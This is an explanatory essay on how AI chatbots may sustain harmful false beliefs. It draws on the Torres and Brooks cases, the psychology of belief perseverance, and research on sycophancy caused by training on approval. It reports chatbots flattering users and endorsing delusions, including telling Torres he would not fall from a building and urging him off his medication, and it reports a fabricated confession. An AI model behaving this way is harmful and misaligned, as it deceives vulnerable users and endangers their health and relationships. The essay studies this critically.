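# How AI systems could entrench beliefs that harm the people who hold them

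## Harmful beliefs and the AI systems said to sustain them

People have always held on to false beliefs that make them lose money, health or friends. In recent years journalists, psychiatrists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether artificial intelligence makes this worse. A program that writes fluently and readily agrees may lead a person to keep a belief they would otherwise have dropped. Some researchers also worry about whole populations, because AI systems select much of what people read and watch. Assessing the claim requires understanding psychology, how companies train their products, and what it means for a belief to harm the person who holds it. Much of the public discussion goes back to a few individual cases, two of which left transcripts thousands of pages long.

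### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for spreadsheets and legal questions until May 2025, when he began discussing with it the idea that the world is a computer simulation. According to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), he had just been through a difficult breakup, and the chatbot's replies grew longer and more rapturous. He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. He followed the chatbot's instructions to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut ties with friends and family. He spent up to 16 hours a day typing. At one point he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it with his whole soul, and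 ChatGPT replied that he would not fall if he truly believed.

Torres's belief changed rather than ended. He needed 20 dollars to renew his subscription, and when the chatbot's schemes for raising it failed, he demanded the truth. ChatGPT then generated a confession, according to which it had manipulated him and twelve other people and was now undergoing a moral reformation. Torres believed that too, and when the Times published its report in June 2025, he thought that he was corresponding with a sentient AI and that he had a mission to stop OpenAI from removing the AI's morality.

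The technology writer John Gruber (2025) doubted that Torres had been stable beforehand, given his prescriptions, and pointed out that Torres himself had raised the simulation idea. Torres and his mother told the Times that he had no history of mental illness that causes breaks with reality, though the paper also described him as emotionally fragile at the time. Gruber's doubt weakens the claim that a chatbot can derange a perfectly healthy man much more than it weakens the claim that a chatbot can sustain a belief and make it more harmful, whoever thought of it first.

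Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lives outside Toronto, began by asking ChatGPT a question about pi. Over about three weeks in May 2025 and some 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had invented a new mathematics, in which numbers change over time, and that it could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. He wrote to security agencies to warn them. He had not finished high school and had doubts, so he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. The Times investigated his case, and DT Next also ran the investigation, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

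*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a later magazine profile, gives the fullest account of the harm to Brooks. He barely ate, used up a week of holiday, did his job badly and withdrew from his three sons. He looked for government agents in the line of cars outside his son's school. When his older brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks began to play down the belief around him, and the chatbot responded with sympathy for the rejection.

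Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing in the theory, though only at the second attempt. He first described the theory in leading terms, and Gemini's answer compared him to Einstein. On 24 May he presented it as a neutral hypothetical, and Gemini estimated the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero. He passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour until he could no longer believe it. He later left his job to work for the Human Line Project, a support group for people with similar experiences, and in November 2025 he sued OpenAI. The company called his experience heartbreaking and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. It had not filed a defence by March 2026.

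Clinicians disagreed about what had happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought that his cannabis use mattered. His own therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for a run of conversation in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. Given the clinicians' disagreement, the term should not suggest a diagnosis. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases. That count shows that spirals occur but not how often, since nobody knows how many people have had one without coming forward.

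### How the systems work

ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Everything the user has typed so far shapes those predictions. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors. Once the scene is about an earth-shattering kind of mathematics, advice to take a break and get some sleep would not fit well.

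Recommender systems, the older technology, rank existing posts, videos or products for each user by an estimate of how that user will react. The feeds of the large social media and video platforms depend on these rankings. A recommender can show someone who half believes something a stream of material from people who believe it fully, if such people exist. A chatbot can produce arguments for a belief that nobody else holds, which is roughly what Brooks received.

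*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the stages in which developers train chatbots. The model first learns from text. People then judge its answers, and a second program, the preference model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the preference model. Companies now add other material, such as artificial examples generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central. The problem is that most of these judgements record what raters liked at the time, before they could find out whether the advice was any good.

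Optimising a system for engagement means tuning it to increase what users do, such as clicks, time spent or return visits, rather than what they approve of. Recommenders have long worked this way, but people dispute how far chatbots do. Andrea Vallone, then a safety research lead at OpenAI, told the Times that the company optimised ChatGPT for retention and not for engagement, meaning that it wanted people to come back regularly but not to stay for hours. The difference is real but perhaps smaller than it sounds, because return visits are a common measure of engagement and a harmful belief can bring a user back every day, as when a man thinks he is saving the world's banks.

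Training on approval or engagement can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the truth. Users tend to like models that praise them, as Toner put it, so a developer can easily go too far. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update so fawning that the company began withdrawing it within days. Brooks's conversation began the following month, on the supposedly more balanced version.

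Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different things. The definitions collected in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) include agreeing with factual errors, endorsing what a user did in a personal quarrel, supporting a user's politics, and failing to question how a user has framed a problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) introduces the term "social sycophancy" for affirming users themselves, their actions and their self-image. Brooks received much of this affirmation along with the false mathematics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's safety tools on one of his conversations, which was more than 200 messages long. Milton reports that the chatbot agreed unwaveringly in 86 per cent of the messages and flattered Brooks as unique in 91 per cent.

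A single flattering reply may be defensible, but *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the harm to a pattern of accommodation. In its example, a user suggests that someone is persecuting him and takes the chatbot's sympathetic elaboration as confirmation. *Position* (2026) raises a similar concern about the failure to separate reassurance from endorsement. A frightened person needs to hear that their fear makes sense, but if they hear it often enough, they may conclude that there is something to be afraid of.

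Memory affects how far such a pattern can build. Within one conversation, the model processes the earlier messages again each time it composes a reply. Cross-chat memory also carries details from old conversations into new ones. (The Times dates this ChatGPT feature to February 2025 and Milton to April, both before Brooks asked about pi.) In a small test of the effect of accumulated context, Times reporters gave excerpts from Brooks's conversation, fewer than 20 messages at a time, to Gemini and to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and had each write the next reply. Both continued to confirm his breakthroughs, much as ChatGPT had. Yet Gemini had dismissed the same story when Brooks described it coolly in a fresh chat. This suggests that what the conversation already contained mattered more than the brand of chatbot, though the test used models from mid-2025 and is little guide to how later ones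 behave.

### What makes a belief harmful

A harmful belief leaves the person who holds it worse off than they would have been without it. Without his belief, Torres would presumably have kept taking his medication. A belief can also do harm without leading to a dramatic act. Brooks's belief frightened him and took up hours that he would have spent with his sons.

The beliefs in these cases were false, but a belief can be false without being harmful. Torres's false idea that he could fly would have killed him had he acted on it, whereas someone who wrongly thinks that bats are blind is not harmed by the mistake. Learning the truth can also hurt. Brooks called the moment when he understood that his discovery was imaginary "totally devastating", though it was still in his interest to find out.

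Researchers disagree about whether false beliefs can be helpful. In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most mentally healthy people rate themselves too highly, overestimate their control over events and expect too much of the future, and that these "positive illusions" support happiness and productive work. C. Randall Colvin and Jack Block disputed this in the 1990s. One difficulty is that people who report an inflated view of themselves may also overstate their happiness. Colvin, Block and David Funder later found that people who saw themselves more favourably than others saw them tended to strike observers as poorly adjusted. The dispute concerns mild exaggerations, such as the overconfidence that lets someone apply for a job they will probably not get. If Taylor and Brown are right, a little flattery from a chatbot could do some good, but their argument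 does not apply to a belief like Brooks's, which led him to contact the security services.

### By whose standard?

Whether a belief harms the person who holds it depends on what that person's interests are, and philosophers disagree about this. On the simplest account, a person's interests are whatever they want now, so a belief harms them only when it frustrates their present wishes. On an objective account of welfare, goods such as health, friendship and knowledge are in a person's interests whether or not they care about them. On a third account, a person's interests are what they would endorse if they had accurate information and the time and freedom to reflect.

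A woman who believes that a chatbot puts her in touch with spirits might be calm and happy but no longer speak to her family, who doubt it. The Times describes a similar real case. Allyson, a 29-year-old mother of two, came to see Kael, an entity she communicated with through ChatGPT, as her true partner. She insisted that she was living a normal life, but she and her husband were divorcing.

The imagined woman suffers no harm if harm is judged by her present wishes. This is hard to accept because her belief in the spirits produced those wishes, including her wish for no contact with her family. If a belief is judged by the desires it created, almost any belief will count as harmless. By the standard of objective welfare, she is harmed, because she has lost her family and her contentment does not make up for that loss.

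A man might convert to a strict religion, move into its community, give away most of his savings and see his parents twice a year. Judged by a list of objective goods, his losses are much the same as the woman's. We could conclude from such a list that he isn't harmed only if it also counted gains, perhaps fellowship or a sense of purpose, and then the conclusion would depend on who wrote the list. His fellow believers would say that an outsider's list leaves out the greatest good.

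Reflective endorsement handles this pair better, because it depends on how each of them would respond to fuller information. The woman's belief rests on a claim about where certain words come from. If she understood how a language model generates text, and saw it produce quite different spirits for somebody else, she might well give up that belief. The convert probably grew up among unbelievers, knows their arguments and has decided against them. His case is stronger because of how he came to his belief and how he holds it, not because the belief is more familiar. If his community had hidden all criticism from him, his case would look more like hers. And if she fully understood language models and still chose her spirits, it would be hard to say that she was mistaken about her own interests.

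Reflective endorsement is also an imperfect standard, because conversion can change a person's values. Someone might reflect carefully both before and after converting and reach different conclusions, and it is not obvious which conclusion should count. This problem is slight for Torres and Brooks, whose beliefs concerned matters of fact. Neither man needed new values to see that his beliefs were false. In such cases, reflective endorsement is the best standard available, and losses of health, money or family are warning signs but not proof.

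### The trouble with regret

Later regret is an unreliable substitute for ideal reflection, which nobody can observe. Brooks came to regret his belief bitterly, but people can regret a belief only once it has weakened or gone. The more firmly a harmful belief is held in place, the less regret there will be, so judging by regret will make the most entrenched cases look the least harmful.

A lack of expressed regret is weak evidence that a belief is harmless. Suppose that after a year, 95 in 100 people with a harmless belief express no regret, and 90 in 100 people with a harmful but well-protected belief express none either. Hearing no regret from someone then multiplies the odds that their belief is harmless by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If better protection raises the second figure to 95, the factor is exactly 1, and a lack of regret is no evidence either way. Expressed regret is stronger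 evidence. With the original figures, 5 in 100 people express regret about a harmless belief and 10 in 100 about a harmful one, so an expression of regret doubles the odds that the belief is harmful.

Evidence from real conversations is consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues found that most Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them voiced continued belief rather than regret, whereas people who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude often regretted it at once. Someone who sends a badly received message learns of the mistake from the reply, while a belief in a conspiracy theory may go uncorrected for years. The researchers could also see regret only when a user expressed it within the same conversation, and *Situating Vulnerability* notes that damage to a person's judgement typically does not show during the interaction.

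Even when people do come to regret a belief, the regret can mislead them. Torres turned against his first false belief because ChatGPT generated a story about having deceived him, and that story led him directly to the next one. The confession gave Torres the villain he had asked for, and Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Times that it was still sycophantic.

### Situational disempowerment

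Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, have tried to define this kind of harm without deciding for other people what is good for them. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts in ways that don't fit those values. They count an interaction with an AI assistant as disempowering if it moves the person in any of these directions. The researchers devised the definition to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude.

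They illustrate the definition with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead the person to believe, falsely, that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead push them, without their noticing, to adopt the view that economic needs override the environment, when this is not what they care about. Or the person might understand the facts and value the forest, but submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that doesn't express their position. The same three failures could happen in the opposite direction to someone who favours the development, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the forest should be cleared.

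By "values" the researchers mean deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences, and they hold that each person must discover their own. They warn that even a well-intentioned AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs. Deferring to someone else or changing one's behaviour is not disempowering in itself, so the religious convert does not count as disempowered merely because he obeys his elders and lives differently from before.

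Under this definition, someone still has to decide what is accurate. That is easy for beliefs about encryption but much harder for religious beliefs, and the convert's critics could simply say that his beliefs about reality are false. The definition also covers more than harm, since an assistant that tells someone bats are blind has disempowered them very slightly. Authenticity is hard to observe from outside, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment. They chose their three categories because a failure in any of them can lead people to actions they might later regret. Relying on possible regret is more defensible than waiting for people to regret what they did.

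### The charge of paternalism

A serious objection to this line of thought is that adults are entitled to believe false things and to enjoy the company of flatterers. It is paternalistic for a company or a researcher to decide that a user's belief is against the user's interests and set about changing it, and a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users would be doing so on an enormous scale. Many users also clearly like what the critics want to take away. Milton writes that when OpenAI announced a less sycophantic model in the summer of 2025, members of one online group held virtual funerals for the chatbot partners they expected to lose.

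The best reply starts with what the users asked for. Brooks requested a reality check more than 50 times, and Torres wrote, "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth." Both men wanted an honest answer, so giving one would not have imposed anything on them. John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, allowed for this in *On Liberty* in 1859. He thought that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, one may seize him and turn him back without infringing his liberty, since he does not want to fall into the river. Companies also cannot avoid influencing users' beliefs. A company that trains a model on approval already affects what its users will come to believe, and training the model differently would only change that influence.

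Mill preferred to warn people when there was time, and some critics of sycophancy agree. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) proposes, among other measures, teaching people what sycophancy is and offering limits on use that users set and control themselves. Such measures respect autonomy, but warnings may not achieve much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compares three labels with no label among people seeking an AI's advice about personal conflicts. One label disclosed only that the adviser was an AI, another that it was sycophantic, and the third added what sycophancy does to people. The labels changed how participants saw the system and reduced their dependence on it, but did not reduce its influence on them. Chandra and colleagues point out that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect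 that their chatbots were flattering them, yet kept spiralling.

So the objection cannot rest on informed users being free to discount the flattery. It still applies to users who knowingly want a comforting fiction, and to religious or political convictions, which no company has the standing to correct. Even in these cases, it supports only the user's right to hold a belief, which doesn't include a right to have a machine confirm it. If a chatbot declines to confirm that spirits are speaking through it, Allyson is still free to think that they are.

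## Ordinary belief persistence and entrenchment

People often keep a belief after the reasons for it are gone. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called belief perseverance or belief persistence, since the 1970s. Any claim that AI entrenched a belief has to account for this baseline, because the belief might have lasted without AI.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments in which 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fakes. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, a result they had chosen at random beforehand. They then admitted this in a debriefing. The participants understood and accepted the admission, but their ratings of their own ability and their predictions of future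 scores still followed the false results.

Wishful thinking cannot explain this persistence, since participants who were told they had failed held on to an unflattering belief. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing, also kept their false impressions. But Ross and colleagues report that when the experimenters also explained the perseverance effect itself, the participants' mistaken views of themselves generally disappeared.

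*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) extended the research from beliefs about oneself to beliefs about the world. Seventy Stanford undergraduates took part in the first experiment. Apart from a control group, each student read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, along with the answers each had supposedly given on a test of risk-taking. The successful firefighter took more risks in half the booklets and fewer in the other half. The students wrote a page explaining the pattern they saw. Most of them were then told that the experimenters had made up the evidence, had shown other students the opposite pattern, and did not know the true relationship. Their beliefs weakened only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

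A second experiment, with 60 students, isolated the effect of writing an explanation. In one measure, the students guessed how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions. The table gives the average difference between the two guesses, in percentage points, for each group of ten students.

| | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious men succeed | Gap |
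|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Debriefing, after writing an explanation | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Debriefing, no explanation written | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

By this measure, debriefed students who had explained the pattern kept about 84 per cent of the original gap, compared with about 45 per cent for those who had not explained it. Anderson and colleagues argue that an explanation stops depending on the data that prompted it. A student may have pictured a bold firefighter running into a burning building while a timid one stands by. That picture still makes sense after the student learns that the case histories were invented. One student warned the experimenters that their study would fail because they would never convince anybody of the opposite relationship.

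The percentages are rough because each group had only ten students, and the students had held these beliefs for only a few minutes, on a subject that hardly mattered to them. The experiments show that a belief can persist with very little support, but they are a poor guide to how strongly people hold beliefs they care about. The students also wrote their own explanations, so a chatbot that explains a user's theory at length might not entrench the belief as much.

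### When it is reasonable to hold on

Anderson and colleagues accepted that persisting in a belief can be rational. Someone with plenty of independent support for a theory should be suspicious of a single contrary report, and even a discredited case history may remind a reader of sound evidence they had forgotten. They objected only that they could lead similar students to opposite conclusions with equal ease, even though the two conclusions could not both be true.

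It is harder to defend two people who disagree more after reading the same mixed evidence. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Both sides reported more extreme views afterward. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly asks whether such polarization has to be unreasonable.

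Keeping a belief by dismissing all contrary evidence in advance is certainly unreasonable. A dogmatist who believes that capital punishment deters crime reasons that any evidence against this must be misleading, so he may ignore it. But new evidence can remove his justification for that belief, and with it his reason for ignoring the evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, his conclusion would also depend on which one he happened to consult first.

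The participants spent more effort on the unwelcome study than on the welcome one and often found real weaknesses in it, which is better than rejecting it merely because they disbelieved its conclusion. Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, whom Socrates tries to persuade that the soul is immortal. Cebes is a dogmatist if he rejects the argument merely because he disbelieves its conclusion. But if his disbelief makes him examine the argument more closely and he finds a genuine equivocation, his objection is as good as anyone else's.

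It can also be reasonable to look harder for other explanations when evidence conflicts with a belief. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. Someone who believes the death penalty deters murder takes the figures as confirmation, while a sceptic looks for another cause. If the sceptic finds a plausible one, she is right to give the figures less weight. Scientists also spend most of their effort on results that don't fit their theory, and few people criticise them for it.

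This habit leaves people with a lopsided collection of evidence. Kelly compares it to hearing about a man called Leopold from a single informant, who passes on everything bad about him and nothing good. A listener who doesn't know the informant is doing this can reasonably think badly of Leopold, but has to reconsider on finding out. Kelly argues that, in the same way, anyone who learns about selective scrutiny should become less confident in the beliefs it has probably favoured. In *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias*, a 2022 talk, he points out that he based the argument on the psychology available when he made it.

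In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Dorst goes further and argues that people can know that they scrutinise selectively and still be rational at each step. His argument depends on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that a person can't be sure how to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a study contains a flaw, and that she would find half of the flaws that exist. She then has a 25 per cent chance of finding one and becoming certain. Under standard probability theory, the other 75 per cent of the time her confidence that there is a flaw should fall to about 33 per cent, so on average it stays at 50 per cent.

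In Dorst's model, a failed search is harder to interpret, because she may wonder whether she is missing something. If the study has a flaw that she overlooked, the rational level of confidence is two-thirds. If the study is sound, it is one-third. She cannot be sure which of these applies to her. The average is now

(0.25 × 1) + (0.25 × 2/3) + (0.5 × 1/3) ≈ 0.58,

so she can expect to come away more suspicious of the study than she was. She can also expect each such search to make her beliefs more accurate. Yet a long run of searches aimed only at unwelcome studies will carry her steadily in one direction. Dorst simulated two groups of agents who began undecided and always chose the search they expected to be most informative. One group was better at spotting flaws in studies on one side of the question and the other group in studies on the other side, and over 300 searches they drifted apart.

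Dorst concedes that a person choosing a policy for life would expect to do better by scrutinising both sides evenly. This probably weakens his argument more than he allows, because people can adopt such policies. He cites experiments in which telling people to examine both sides equally prevented the bias, while telling them to be unbiased did not. His argument therefore defends each instance of uneven scrutiny better than the general habit. Still, he and Kelly give good reasons not to assume that something has gone wrong whenever a person keeps a belief under challenge.

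### How far people move with the evidence

People are less stubborn than many psychologists and journalists thought for some years. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published an experiment on the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe the claim. This "backfire effect" became famous because it implied that correcting people could do more harm than good.

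The backfire effect has not held up well. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 contested issues with more than 10,000 participants, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that none of them backfired. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also failed to find the effect in three large survey experiments, one of which again tested views on capital punishment. Nyhan himself accepted in a 2021 review that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He argued that political myths persist because the improvement fades, or because politicians and media outlets overwhelm it by repeating claims that better suit people's existing views.

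The best-known account of belief surviving disproof is also in doubt. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither came. According to the book, the group decided that the light they had spread had prevented the flood, believed more firmly than ever and began to seek converts. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a conviction that conflicts with the facts, which believers can relieve by persuading others.

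An independent scholar, also named Thomas Kelly, has since read the researchers' notes in a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, shows that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Its members had sent out announcements, planned a book and tried hard to persuade teenagers who visited. After the predicted date passed, he writes, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved.

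The researchers had also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken, who was under cover, as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at a new message and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, followed him. Riecken said he had doubts and asked for help with them, and Laughead gave a long speech in which he said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message explaining that the flood had been called off.

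Most of this comes from notes by the researchers and their paid observers, so the evidence of early recruiting is hard to dismiss. Kelly's claim that Riecken drove the new message is less secure, because it rests largely on the order of events, and Martin had already tried one message before Riecken intervened. Kelly also cites studies of a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group in which a failed prophecy did not produce the zeal the theory predicts. The Jehovah's Witnesses, who have named several dates for the end of the world, won fewer converts after those predictions failed, but the group still exists.

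None of this refutes the theory of cognitive dissonance, which has a large body of laboratory research behind it. Harmon-Jones, a psychologist who works on dissonance, accused a sceptical New Yorker article of leaving out experts' concerns in order to discredit the theory. But the UFO group can no longer serve as proof that disappointed believers become more committed. People generally seem to move towards the evidence, though less than they should. When a belief stays just as strong after repeated challenges, the cause is worth investigating.

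### Three tests of entrenchment

A belief is entrenched when some continuing process restores or protects it whenever someone or something challenges it. Researchers have no agreed way of recognising this, and the three tests used here are this reference's own synthesis:

- **Supply:** does something outside the holder's own reasoning keep providing support for the belief?
- **Response:** does that support grow when the belief meets a challenge?
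- **Recovery:** does the belief regain its strength after a correction has weakened it?

A belief that meets all three is entrenched. Many beliefs will meet one or two, and the matter is then one of degree.

A small calculation shows how the tests work. Suppose a man is 90 per cent sure that a colleague is plotting to have him dismissed, which is to say that he puts the odds at 9 to 1. He learns that she praised him to their manager, and then, separately, that an email he had found suspicious was about someone else. He judges each fact to be three times as likely if there is no plot as if there is one. In the language of probability, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 3. To update his odds, he multiplies them by the ratio for each independent fact:

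9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1

He is now at even odds, or 50 per cent. But suppose that he takes each fact to an adviser. The adviser suggests that the colleague praised him to cover her tracks, and that she planted the email for him to find. If he regards each argument as worth 3 to 1 in favour of the plot, the calculation becomes

9 × (1/3 × 3) × (1/3 × 3) = 9

and he is as sure as when he started.

A second man has no adviser but began at 81 to 1 because of things he saw earlier. The same two facts bring him down to 9 to 1. Both men are now 90 per cent sure, so an observer who asked only about their confidence could not tell them apart. Two more facts of the same kind would bring the second man to even odds, while the man with the adviser would still be at 9 to 1. In ordinary persistence, a person starts with high confidence and loses some with each contrary fact, whereas in entrenchment a source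 such as the adviser keeps restoring what is lost.

The result depends heavily on the strength of the replies. If the first man treated each reply as only 2 to 1 evidence for his belief, two rounds would leave him at 4 to 1, and his belief would decline slowly. If he treated each as 4 to 1 evidence, he would end at 16 to 1, and every new reason for doubt would leave him more convinced. The order in which he hears the facts and replies doesn't affect the final odds. He could hear both facts on a weekend away, come home at even odds, and return to 9 to 1 after an evening with the adviser. This is the simplest form of recovery, and a researcher who measured his belief just before that evening would have recorded a successful correction.

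The man's arithmetic is correct, but he is wrong to value the replies at 3 to 1. If the adviser would have found something to say whether or not there was a plot, the replies are equally likely either way and should not change his belief. He is like the person whose only informant dislikes Leopold. Even if he knows that the adviser leans one way, he may still go wrong, because he has to work out how much to discount each argument, and some may contain a real point. Chandra and colleagues gave a simulated Bayesian user much the same problem.

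True beliefs can pass all three tests. A biology student might read a creationist pamphlet, begin to doubt evolution, and regain her confidence when her teacher answers the pamphlet point by point. The support comes from outside, responds to the challenge, and works. So entrenchment is not a fault in itself. It matters whether the support depends on the belief being true. The teacher could not have answered so well if evolution were false, at least not to a student who checked the answers. The worrying cases are harmful beliefs whose support would have continued whether or not they were true.

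### Human precedents

Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774 but never accepted the new chemistry that Antoine Lavoisier built on it. He defended phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to give off, until his death in 1804, by which time most chemists had accepted Lavoisier's theory. Priestley was obstinate and had a great deal of earlier work to protect. Few people supplied him with arguments, and he produced most of his defence himself, so his belief fails the supply test and is an example of persistence rather than entrenchment. The belief of a scientist whose sponsor paid for favourable studies each time an unfavourable one appeared would pass the test.

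A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noted that, if Kelly's account is right, Festinger and his colleagues were the ones who clung to a failed prediction and campaigned to spread it. Unlike Martin, they had a prestigious theory and a receptive profession, and their version lasted for decades.

A cult provides the support that Priestley lacked. Martin's followers had a leader who received fresh messages, companions who shared their hopes, and a revered brother, Riecken, who declared at the critical moment that his doubts were gone. That night, their belief met the tests of supply and response. If Kelly is right about what followed, it failed the test of recovery, because the support stopped when Martin recanted and the group broke up. Other groups may sustain their beliefs better. Some teach their members in advance why outsiders will disagree, which makes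 the belief system self-sealing and protects it more durably than a well-timed message does.

Two people are sometimes enough to sustain a delusion. The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, or shared delusion, in 1877. In the typical case, one person has a delusion and a second, who lives closely with the first and sees few other people, comes to share it. Whenever the second person has doubts, the first explains them away. Clinicians have traditionally separated the pair, and the second person's belief often fades, though not always. This is a rough version of the supply test. If the belief fades, the companion was sustaining it, but if it persists, the second person has probably found their own reasons for it, perhaps as the Stanford students did for their beliefs about firefighters.

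A ruler surrounded by flatterers is the closest parallel to the man with the adviser. *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, describes such a court using captured documents and interviews with former officials. Saddam Hussein's subordinates were afraid to bring him bad news and exaggerated the strength of his forces. He doubted that the Americans would march on Baghdad, and he lost power within weeks of their invasion. In a court like his, a leader who voices a doubt tends to get more reassurance, since no official wants to be the one to confirm it. The flatterers don't have to believe what they say or coordinate with each other, as long as each of them fares better by agreeing with the leader.

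### Whether AI differs in kind

Both Saddam's generals and a chatbot that agrees too readily could meet all three tests. The obvious differences between them are of degree, and one is availability. Flatterers gather around people with power or money, and a shared delusion needs someone close at hand. Allan Brooks talked with ChatGPT for an average of about 14 hours a day, longer than most human flatterers could keep up.

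A chatbot can also tailor a reply to one person's objection within seconds. A cult has one doctrine for everybody, so a member with an unusual doubt may find that nobody has an answer to it. Martin's first message after the saucers failed to arrive did not satisfy her followers. Courtiers mislead one ruler at a time, whereas a popular model may slant its answers the same way for a great many users at once. That raises the possibility of lock-in, in which a belief comes to dominate a whole population.

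There are two better candidates for a difference in kind. The first is that a chatbot builds its replies from what the user has typed, so its support may not come from outside the user's own reasoning. It still seems right to count the chatbot as an outside source, though one that follows the user's lead, because it writes back, and Brooks could hardly have produced on his own the mathematics that impressed him. Someone who talks himself into a theory by writing in a notebook has no such source and is merely persisting in a belief.

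The other candidate is that a chatbot's replies don't come from a person who might tire of the belief or give it up. Human support for a belief tends to end eventually. Martin recanted, courtiers desert, and a companion in a delusion may get better. A chatbot's support doesn't end in these ways, but it has weaknesses that a courtier's lacks. The developer can change the chatbot overnight for everyone, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A user can also ask the question neutrally in a new chat, as Brooks eventually did with Gemini, after which he did not regain his belief.

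On balance these look like differences of degree, though large ones. They put an ordinary recruiter or accountant in a position once limited to people in palaces or very isolated households. The comparison with flatterers does not extend to motive. A courtier agrees because he wants promotion or fears punishment, whereas a chatbot's habit of agreeing most likely comes from the way its developers train it.

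## Why training on approval and engagement can favour false beliefs

A company can end up with a chatbot that sustains false beliefs without anyone there wanting it to. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People reward confirmation, giving higher ratings on average to answers that agree with them.
2. Training reproduces whatever people reward.
3. Some false beliefs bring users back more often than the truth would.
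4. A system optimised over a long enough period therefore gains by maintaining those beliefs, even at some cost in the short run.

The first two premises are enough to produce flattery. A flattering chatbot may sustain a false belief as a side effect of agreeing with someone who holds it, but it would agree just as readily if that person changed their mind. Training will favour a particular belief, and steer users towards it or back to it, only if all four premises hold. The developer doesn't have to intend this for the premises to hold, only to pick a measure of success and optimise for it.

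### Rewarding agreement

People tend to reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer they preferred. Raters also tended to favour truthful answers, so they don't always choose an answer that agrees with the user over a more accurate one.

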